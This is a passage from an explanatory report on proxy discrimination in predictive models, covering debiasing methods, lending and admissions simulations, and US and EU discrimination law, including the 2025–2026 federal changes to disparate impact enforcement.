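- They should predict the outcome well.

Later versions replace the first goal with an opponent. One model, the *encoder*, turns the features into a new set of numbers, R. A second model predicts the outcome from R, while a third, the *adversary*, tries to guess the trait from R. The first two learn to minimise

error in predicting Y − λ × adversary's error in predicting Z

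and the adversary keeps learning to reduce its own error. A larger λ makes the encoder work harder to hide the trait. If R becomes truly independent of the trait, any rule based only on R will accept the same share of each group on average.

The trait is required for training. It is required at decision time only if the encoder takes it as an input, but leaving it out can lose useful information. In the university example, an encoder given both X and Z can subtract one from the other, but an encoder given only X would have to discard nearly everything useful in the score, because higher scores are more common in the advantaged group.

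Ghili and colleagues found an extreme case of this drawback when they ran Zemel and colleagues' method on their three datasets. In each dataset, the method made the same prediction for everyone. It rated everyone in the income data a low earner and everyone in the German credit data a good credit risk. This left no gap between groups but made the predictions useless. Different weights on the method's three goals might have worked better.

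The opposite failure is that the trait stays in the representation but the adversary is too weak to detect it, which can also happen in an audit. An adversary that adds up weighted features would do no better than chance on the matching and differing answers above, but a model that compared the answers would be right every time. Elazar and Goldberg found the same problem in real text in 2018. They trained encoders until the adversary could do no better than chance at guessing the writer's race, sex or age, then trained a new classifier on the finished representations. It recovered these traits at rates well above chance. An auditor should therefore test a representation with new and stronger models, not the adversary used in training.

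### Changing only the part that reveals the trait

Some methods change only a small part of the model. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* removes proxy use from trained models by replacing a flagged calculation with a constant. In the earlier example of the segregated bank, this method would replace the check on the applicant's neighbourhood with a fixed answer. The bank might then approve keen applicants everywhere. Finding the calculation requires data on race, but running the repaired model doesn't. Proxies too weak to be flagged would stay in the model.

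Sharma's *feature adjuster*, from *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, changes a single feature before the model sees it. Sharma gives the example of a lender that caps the length of credit history, so that the feature no longer reveals who is old but still says something about experience with credit. The adjuster learns such a change automatically. For each person, it calculates a correction, δ, from their *other* features and adds it to the flagged one. Training minimises

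M² + λ × average of δ²

where M is a smoothed version of the test statistic, the group's highest share in any range of the feature. Smoothing matters because small corrections have to change M gradually for the program to learn from them. A smaller λ allows larger corrections and hides the trait more thoroughly. The program needs the trait only during training.

Sharma tried this on the Californian census data in which education level had been flagged as a proxy for "some other race". The model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Its AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it, so there was little accuracy to preserve.

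| Version of the education feature | Group's highest share in any range | AUC gained by including it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 0.009 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.008 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 0.005 |
| Random noise added instead | 20% | none |

These figures are for a neural network adjuster, and an adjuster made of decision trees gave similar results. The group made up about 12 percent of the sample, so at λ = 0.05 the feature alone revealed little about group membership, but it kept more than three quarters of its predictive value. Random noise hid membership less well and destroyed the feature's predictive value.

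However, like Sharma's test, the adjuster deals with one feature at a time and doesn't reduce what the features reveal *together*. The income model receives the adjusted feature along with all the features the adjuster used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original education level exactly. This may partly explain why the model lost so little accuracy. The experiment also didn't measure whether the adjusted feature narrowed the gap between groups in the model's predictions.

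## Does removing proxies make decisions fairer?

According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and they usually remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which makes the model less accurate.

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess simulated a mortgage lender to see what such deletions achieve. They used applications from the Boston area in 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with a survey. The records show which applications succeeded but not who repaid, so they simulated the defaults and matched the overall default rate to real figures. They trained a model on 2,000 applicants, with about 50 variables each, and applied it to 2,000 others.

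A model that used race as an input predicted different default rates for white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Much of the difference remained when race was removed. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race, including education level and property type, reduced the disparity only slightly, according to Stanford GSB.

In the simulation, by design, race has no effect on default once the other characteristics are known. The gap therefore came from differences in applicants' circumstances, and the model could produce it without inferring anyone's race. Deleting proxies can close such a gap only if it also removes the information about those circumstances, and the remaining variables still contained much of that information.

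### Testing outcomes instead of inputs

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) argues that leaving a trait out of an algorithm's inputs doesn't answer a complaint of discrimination, because the other inputs can reveal the trait. Goldman Sachs, for example, responded to a complaint that a man's credit limit was twenty times higher than his wife's by saying that its algorithms didn't have customers' gender. In the paper's Boston mortgage data, the other variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. Ordinary mortgage variables also predicted race better than zip codes did, so banning zip codes would have left a stronger proxy in place.

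A regulator could instead allow only an approved list of features. Gillis objects that a list of traditional credit variables would keep shutting out people without credit records. In 2010, about 11 percent of American adults had no record, and another 8.3 percent had one that a standard scoring model couldn't use.

Gillis proposes that regulators run each lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. They could then check whether similar borrowers pay the same, and whether the rule widens or narrows price gaps compared with the lender's older method. Gillis and Spiess liken this to bank stress tests. The regulator's data would include race, so lenders wouldn't have to collect it. Keeping the data secret would stop lenders from tuning their models to pass.

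Reading a list of a model's variables is a poor substitute for checking its predictions for each group. Gillis and Spiess fitted the same kind of model to ten samples from one population. The selected variables differed noticeably from sample to sample, but the predictions for each racial group hardly changed. A regulator who judged the models by their variables could have reached different verdicts on nearly identical pricing.

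Outcome tests also have problems, because their results depend on which borrowers a regulator chooses and which borrowers count as similar. One pricing rule produced similar predictions for each racial group in the more rural areas around Boston and quite different ones in urban Suffolk County. If similar borrowers must match on income, credit score and time in their job, the test still allows a lender to charge racial groups different prices to the extent that the groups differ on these measures. Every model passes automatically if borrowers must match on everything that predicts default.

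### When using the trait helps the disadvantaged group

The same feature can be stronger evidence in one group than in another. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, for example, not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white one. When Gillis simulated this case, a model that used race predicted more similar default risks for the two groups than one that didn't.

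The university in the earlier certificate example could also gain from knowing each applicant's group. Only 33 percent of group A's applicants without a certificate are able, compared with 44 percent of group B's, because more of B's applicants never had a chance to take the course. With 1,000 places, the results are as follows:

| What the university knows | Students from A and B | Able students |
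|---|---|---|
| Certificate only | 571 and 429 | 607 |
| Certificate and group | 400 and 600 | 625 |
| Certificate and access to the course | 500 and 500 | 650 |

Using group membership produces a class with more able students and more students from group B. Here, group is a rough proxy for access to the course, and recording access directly works even better.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan reported a similar pattern in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). They simulated college admissions using a national survey that followed Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988. When the predictor of college grades had access to race, the simulated college could admit a class that was both more diverse and better performing than it could with a race-blind predictor. They also argue that a college that values diversity should still use the most accurate predictor, and pursue diversity by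 setting different cut-offs for different groups.

The effect can go the other way. In the New York bail data described earlier, a model that used race openly would have lowered the share of Black men among those released. Gillis likewise warns that using a trait is unlikely to narrow a gap when the trait is directly related to the outcome. Nobody can tell which way the effect will go without testing the model.

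### What a simpler model loses

Deleting a proxy is one way of simplifying a model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplification has a cost for disadvantaged groups under certain conditions. They consider an institution that ranks applicants by some valuable quality, f, such as their chance of graduating. An advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D, both apply. The main assumptions are:

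- Once we know an applicant's features, x, their group makes no difference to f.
- Group D becomes scarcer at every higher level of f. Formally, if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of all applicants with those features and that group.
- Every different combination of features gives a different value of f, and no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence.
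- A simple rule fixes the values of some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone who matches the same score, which is their average f.

For every simple rule, there is then a more complex rule that does at least as well on both average f and group D's share of places, however many places there are. For at least one number of places, the more complex rule does strictly better on both.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply to a college with a test score and an essay:

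| Test | Essay | Chance of graduating | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | Weak | 20% | 10 | 50 |

The college stops reading essays and draws lots among the 100 people with strong tests. It could do better by first admitting the ten people from group D who also have strong essays, then drawing lots among the other 90.

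| Rule | 10 places: graduation rate and students from D | 50 places: graduation rate and students from D |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 75%, 3 | 75%, 15 |
| Test only, but D's ten strongest applicants go first | 90%, 10 | 77%, 19 |
| Test and essay for everyone | 90%, 2 | 90%, 10 |

If the college has 50 places, bringing back the essay for everyone would reduce group D's places from 15 to 10. The theorem guarantees only that *some* more complex rule is better on both counts, and the better rule in this example treats the two groups differently.

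Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is that removing a feature can give a decision-maker an incentive to use group membership. If the college sees both the test and the essay, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict whether they will graduate. But if it sees only the test, group does help, because 77 percent of group A's strong test-takers would graduate, compared with 70 percent of group D's. A college that cared only about graduation would then favour group A, and with 50 places it would admit nobody from D.

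Something similar may have happened in American hiring after some places barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help people with convictions. In a large field experiment that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after these bans. A common interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

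These results depend heavily on the assumption about disadvantage, which fails in the certificate example. Group B is underrepresented there among those who failed the course as well as among certificate holders, which is why being in group B counted in an applicant's favour. A lower average f isn't enough to guarantee the results. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, group D has a slightly lower average f than group A (0.174 compared with 0.182), but a higher average among people with the same value of the more important feature (0.825 compared with 0.72 for one value, and 0.05 compared with 0.047 for the other). Dropping the less important feature would therefore give the institution a reason to favour group D.

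The theorem also assumes that every feature affects f. It therefore gives no reason to keep a feature that only reveals someone's group, such as a shopping habit with no other connection to repayment.

### The case for restricting inputs

Equal rates across groups can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Suppose an employer hires 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women, but rejects every woman with young children and hires enough other women to reach 30 percent. Comparing the hiring rates of men and women would not reveal the problem, while a ban on using information about children would address it directly. Hellman's objection to charging Amy more for life insurance because she suffered domestic abuse also doesn't depend on how abuse victims fare on average.

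Gillis accepts that leaving out a protected trait might count as a fair procedure regardless of its effect on disparities, but she doubts that a model really leaves it out when other features reveal it. Her doubt probably applies less to a fact like past abuse, which may appear in only a few records, than to race or sex.

Restrictions on inputs are also easier to enforce. An interviewer who has met an applicant can't prove that the applicant's race played no part in the decision, but a company that uses an algorithm can guarantee that the algorithm never received a particular column of data. A regulator can check this from the company's documentation, without choosing a test population or deciding how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

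Improving outcomes may also require treating groups differently. In the college example, the better rule ranks a person from group D above a person from group A with an identical test and essay. Some people would see this as unfair to the applicant from group A, and Gillis says it is questionable whether American law would allow a lender to use a protected trait to reduce disparities. But she points out that bans on inputs also redistribute costs. If older people default more often and a lender can't take age into account, younger borrowers may pay part of the cost.

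### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An institution can reduce a gap without banning features or giving the model anyone's race. Many different models are often about equally accurate, because they make similar numbers of mistakes about different people. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models correctly reject everyone who would default, but each also rejects 100 people who would have repaid:

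| | Good applicants rejected, A and B | Approved, A and B | B's approval rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 and 80 | 380 and 320 | 0.84 |
| Second model | 50 and 50 | 350 and 350 | 1.00 |

The models are equally accurate, so a lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second. Lenders call the ratio in the last column the *adverse impact ratio*. A model that improves this ratio while still meeting the lender's needs is a *less discriminatory alternative*.

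*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives to a given model are common enough that companies should have to look for them. A company that trains one accurate model and stops there may be causing a disparity it could easily have avoided.

The same year, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a way to carry out the search among linear models. Their program minimises the gap between groups while keeping the lender's error rates within strict limits. It either finds a better model or proves that no linear model meets the conditions. They applied it to consumer finance data and found that ordinary training methods can produce unnecessary disparities. A proof that no better linear model exists doesn't rule out a better model of another kind or with different features.

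Real differences in repayment rates also limit what any search can achieve. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 90 would repay in one group and 70 in the other. A perfect model's approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. Each mistake can narrow this gap by at most one point, so a model that makes ten mistakes still has a gap of at least ten points.

A search can also appear to succeed through luck. If a lender tries 1,000 equally good models, and the chance errors in measuring each model's gap are independent and typically about two points, the model that looks best will seem about 6.5 points better than it is. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm run into basic problems when nobody compares the candidates on fresh data. They conclude that a definition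 can't be purely numerical and must include a standard of reasonableness. They also find that the search can be computationally hard, although they describe the mathematical and computational limits as weak in a formal sense.

It is harder to agree on alternatives that are slightly *less* accurate. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* notes the argument that a lender may reject such a model because it doesn't meet the lender's business objective. Upstart and its monitor never settled this question.

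### Proxies that help

Proxies can also help an institution reduce disparities when it has no data on race. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) imagine an organisation that has data on race and uses it to train a model that estimates race from other features. It then passes the model to companies without this data, which use the estimates to train their own models to have equal error rates across groups.

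The estimates don't have to identify individuals correctly. Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let e be 1 if the company's model makes a mistake about a person and 0 if it doesn't. The group's error rate is then

average of (z × e) / average of z

and the company can calculate this with estimates of z between 0 and 1.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group, and the company's model is wrong about 200 applicants, 90 of whom are members. The group's error rate is 90/300, or 30 percent. Suppose also that the estimate of z is 0.45 for each of those 200 applicants and 0.2625 for each of the other 800. The estimates add up to 90 for the first set of applicants and 210 for the second, so they also give an error rate of 30 percent. But every estimate is below one half, so anyone who used them to guess each person's group would identify no members.

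To be useful for training, the estimates have to work for every model the company might choose. Diana and colleagues provide algorithms for learning such estimates and prove that each person's true probability of group membership, given their features, works perfectly if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same features. That condition may fail if, for example, discrimination affects repayment in ways the features don't capture.

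Information about a person's surroundings can also direct help to those who need it. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system to predict which pupils are likely to drop out. Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argue that the state could direct support just as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, because dropping out depends so much on where pupils go to school.

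Suppose 500 pupils attend a school where 30 percent drop out, and another 500 attend one where 5 percent do. Giving support to everyone at the first school would reach 150 of the 175 future dropouts without scoring anyone individually, but the 25 at the second school would get no help. In a lending model, the school someone attended might be among the first features a regulator would want to ban because it reveals so much about disadvantage, but here it is useful for the same reason.

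## When is the use of a proxy unlawful?

Courts in America and Europe ask whether an institution treated someone differently because of a protected trait, or whether its neutral rule did unjustified harm to a group. They rarely need to decide whether a feature is a proxy, though using one can be unlawful on either ground. An institution can often justify harm from a neutral rule, but hardly ever different treatment because of a protected trait.

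### Griggs and the three-step test

Duke Power, an electricity company, confined Black workers at one North Carolina plant to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On 2 July 1965, Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect. That day, the company began requiring new workers in other departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men.

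In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled these requirements unlawful, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. White employees without diplomas were doing the same jobs well, so the company couldn't show that the work required a diploma. The justices also noted that Black North Carolinians had long received an inferior education in segregated schools.

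Congress wrote the resulting test into Title VII in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

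Suppose an employer hired only certificate holders in the earlier example, where 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B had a certificate. Group B's hiring rate would be half of group A's, which is enough for the first step. The employer would have a good defense at the second step, because certificates predict ability equally well in both groups. The case might then depend on the third step, because with 1,000 vacancies, the employer would hire more able people and halve the gap if it also recorded who had access to the course.

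The 1991 law also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or setting different cut-offs based on race or sex. American employers therefore can't simply adopt the separate cut-offs that some economists recommend.

The Federal Reserve adopted a similar "effects test" for credit in 1977. Under this test, a lender's neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

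### The federal change of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". That August, the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, removed the concept from its examination manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the credit rules, went further in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact, but lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait.

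This is the intentional account of a proxy described earlier. It covers a lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but not a training program that selects the same postcodes because they predict default. It is less clear whether it covers a lender that discovers its model reconstructs race and keeps the model for its accuracy, because the lender knows about the effect but may not want it. The rule would also weaken a federal claim like the one against Earnest, whose staff chose college default rates to predict repayment.

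The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making homes "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as signs that Congress cared about effects. The credit statute has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits.

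Critics of the rule have several replies, and the CFPB answers each:

| Critics' argument | The CFPB's answer |
|---|---|
| The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has similar wording, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact there. | That section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact. The credit statute has nothing like it. |
| Punitive damages depend partly on whether a lender's violation was "intentional", so some violations must be unintentional. | The word may distinguish degrees of intention. |
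| A Senate report from 1976 told courts and agencies that they could look at effects, and cited *Griggs*. | A committee report can't override the text. |

The Senate report is strong evidence of what the committee expected, but the Supreme Court now gives such reports much less weight than it did in the 1970s. The Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that it does, though a later order vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

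The CFPB also fears that lenders will weigh protected traits to avoid liability, which would itself be discrimination, and that they will avoid using new models. Opponents replied that it had given no examples of lenders doing this. They argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, so unintended harm will go unchecked. The CFPB answered that neutral policies may still be illegal if they are a pretext for discrimination, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice.

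Both arguments bear on the search for less discriminatory models. A lender can find an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap without giving any model the applicants' race, but it has to compare results by race to choose one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern of the results. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Choosing a model before using it on anyone looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, but *Ricci* was about employment, and the CFPB's rule doesn't settle the point for lenders. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the rule.

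On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The judges will have to interpret the statute themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws.

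### Trade and employment regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on 7 August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* explains. It also abandoned the theory that discrimination can count as an "unfair" business practice, which it had used in 2022 against car dealers that allegedly charged Black and Latino customers more. It will still pursue disparate treatment claims in lending.

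The FTC argues that it lacks the legal authority to bring disparate impact claims, and that the theory would have no limit because almost any policy affects some groups differently. The second argument leaves out the later steps of the test, which let a business justify a policy with unequal effects. The advocacy group Free Press disputes the first in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, arguing that the credit statute gives the FTC this authority.

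The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 document that contains the 80 percent rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent its proposal to the White House for review. In October, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

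Another EEOC proposal would end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Without these reports, regulators would find it harder to notice unequal hiring. The law firm Seyfarth points out that employers must still file the reports until the EEOC issues a final rule.

### What remains in American law

Agencies can stop enforcing a law, but they can't repeal it. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, as the applicants suing Workday are doing. The position under federal law now depends on the type of decision:

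| Decision | Can people sue over disparate impact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Congress put the test into Title VII |
| Home loans | Yes | The Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) |
| Other loans | Disputed | The CFPB's new reading conflicts with earlier court decisions |
| University admissions, for race | No | The Supreme Court ruled out private lawsuits of this kind in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |

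A bank that used the same features for mortgages and credit cards could therefore face a disparate impact claim over its mortgages but, if the CFPB is right, not over its credit cards. One commenter on the CFPB's rule expected banks to keep their testing programmes for this reason.

State law fills some of the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general told residents and businesses in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The guidance creates no new duties, so it mainly warns companies that these states intend to keep bringing cases.

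New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down. The association argues that the rules push lenders into race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB makes the same objection. If judges accept it as a matter of constitutional law, it could threaten state rules as well as federal ones.

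### When a neutral preference helps a disadvantaged group

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering applicants' race. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, but universities may not use essays or other means to restore the system the Court had rejected. The Court did not decide whether a university may choose a race-neutral preference *because* it expects that to increase racial diversity.

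In a July 2025 Justice Department memorandum, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned organisations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for race or sex. According to the memorandum, for instance, a scholarship should not favour first-generation students or "underserved geographic areas" if the organisation chose the criterion to raise the share of a particular racial group. The memorandum is not binding law, but the CFPB's rule defines proxies in almost the same words.

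By this standard, two universities could run identical scholarships for first-generation students, and only the one whose staff had discussed racial diversity would be breaking the law. Texas's percentage plan would also be open to challenge, since the state adopted it after a court stopped its universities from considering race. Hellman reaches the opposite conclusion about a preference for first-generation students, because it doesn't express anything demeaning.

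The leading case so far concerns Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020, the school board dropped the school's entrance exam and reserved places for the top 1.5 percent of pupils at each local middle school. Evaluators choosing among the remaining applicants gave extra credit for low family income and for attending a middle school that had sent few pupils before. The evaluators didn't know anyone's race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent, and a parents' group, Coalition for TJ, sued.

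Their case depended partly on the choice of comparison. Asian American applicants had done much worse than in the previous year, but they still did better than average, making up about 49 percent of applicants and receiving 54 percent of the offers. In 2023, a federal appeals court used the second comparison and ruled for the board. It also found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito objected that, on the appeals court's reasoning, a school could deliberately hold back a successful group as long as the group's share of offers still exceeded its share of applicants.

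Other appeals courts have since disagreed about this:

- **Boston.** In December 2023, judges upheld a plan that awarded most places at selective schools by grades within each postcode. The Supreme Court declined to review it a year later.
- **New York.** In September 2024, judges held that if officials did intend to harm a racial group, any member who lost out can sue, even if the group as a whole did not lose places.
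- **Philadelphia.** In September 2025, judges revived a challenge to a school lottery that favoured certain postcodes, because a jury could find both a racial purpose and a racial effect.

The New York and Philadelphia rulings let the challenges continue and did not decide that the policies were illegal.

Federal policy now tests the use of a feature by the intention behind it. A lender may use a feature that happens to exclude Black applicants, but a university risks its funding if it chooses a feature in order to admit more of them. Supporters see this as a consistent rule against acting on race. In practice, the rule restricts efforts to reduce racial disparities more than it restricts practices that produce them, because structural inequality creates disparities without anyone intending them, while reducing them usually takes deliberate effort.

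### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

Under European Union law, discrimination can be unlawful even if it is unintentional. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence (age is the main exception). In *Test-Achats* (2011), for example, the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

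A neutral-looking criterion can still count as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down the candidate its committee thought most suitable because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't cover her absence. All the other candidates were women, but the Court still found direct sex discrimination because an employer can refuse only women on grounds of pregnancy. The cost to the employer did not justify the refusal.

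In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company treated customers differently depending on their district. It hung meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that residents had tampered with meters. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could claim because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. It told the Bulgarian authorities to treat the policy as direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnicity of most residents. Evidence of this could include stereotyped remarks about Roma and the company's failure to document the alleged tampering. Otherwise the policy would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it, which would be difficult given how offensive and long-lasting it was.

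In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court took a narrower view. A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, but not his Danish-born partner, for extra identification because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside Europe's main free-trade area. The Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, reasoning that ethnicity depends on many factors and that nobody can presume it from country of birth alone.

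### Applying the European test to a model

Weerts and colleagues draw two questions about an algorithm from these decisions. The first is whether it contains a criterion, or combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a trait. The second is whether that criterion or combination contributed significantly to a worse result for the person.

They find no clear threshold for the first question. British judges ask for an "exact correspondence", in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait, though not everyone with the trait has to be disadvantaged. For example, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only men had to pay among people aged 60 to 64. The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on large religious, political or philosophical symbols may be direct discrimination,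 even though the ban could also affect someone wearing a political symbol.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that the decisions mostly fit a "but for" test, which depends on whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the trait. Even a strong statistical link may therefore not be enough. In a well-known census dataset, everyone born in Laos is recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 such people, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would be unlikely to accept birthplace as inextricably linked to race. The category "husband" in the same data is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, which is part of its definition.

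Several features can also form such a link together. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, attendance alone doesn't reveal sex, but attendance plus an age above a certain limit does. Applied to features discussed earlier, the framework suggests the following:

| Feature that lowers a person's score | Likely result in EU law |
|---|---|
| Attendance at a women's college | Direct discrimination, because the penalty falls almost entirely on women and depends on the college being for women |
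| Postcode in a segregated city | Indirect discrimination unless justified; direct if someone chose it for ethnic reasons |
| Distance from parents' home, as in the Dutch student grant checks | Indirect discrimination unless justified |
| 101 weak features that together identify women almost perfectly | Unsettled |

The first row shows the largest difference from American law. A European employer whose model marked down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's did, probably couldn't defend this by arguing that the model was accurate or that it hadn't intended to discriminate. The last row matters most for modern models, and Weerts and colleagues say it is still unclear how complicated a combination judges will accept.

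### Sensitive data and the AI Act

To run these tests, a company needs to know people's traits. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most systems used for admissions, hiring and consumer credit. A developer may process the restricted data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. It must also limit access to the data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

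The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date for uses such as hiring and lending to December 2027 and to keep the requirement of strict necessity.

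The exception allows companies to use sensitive data to correct a model, but it doesn't change what counts as discrimination. Methods that need the trait only during training, such as the discrimination-free insurance price, fit the exception fairly well. Adjusting test scores by applicants' ethnic group is much riskier, because two applicants with the same original score would get different results on grounds of ethnicity.
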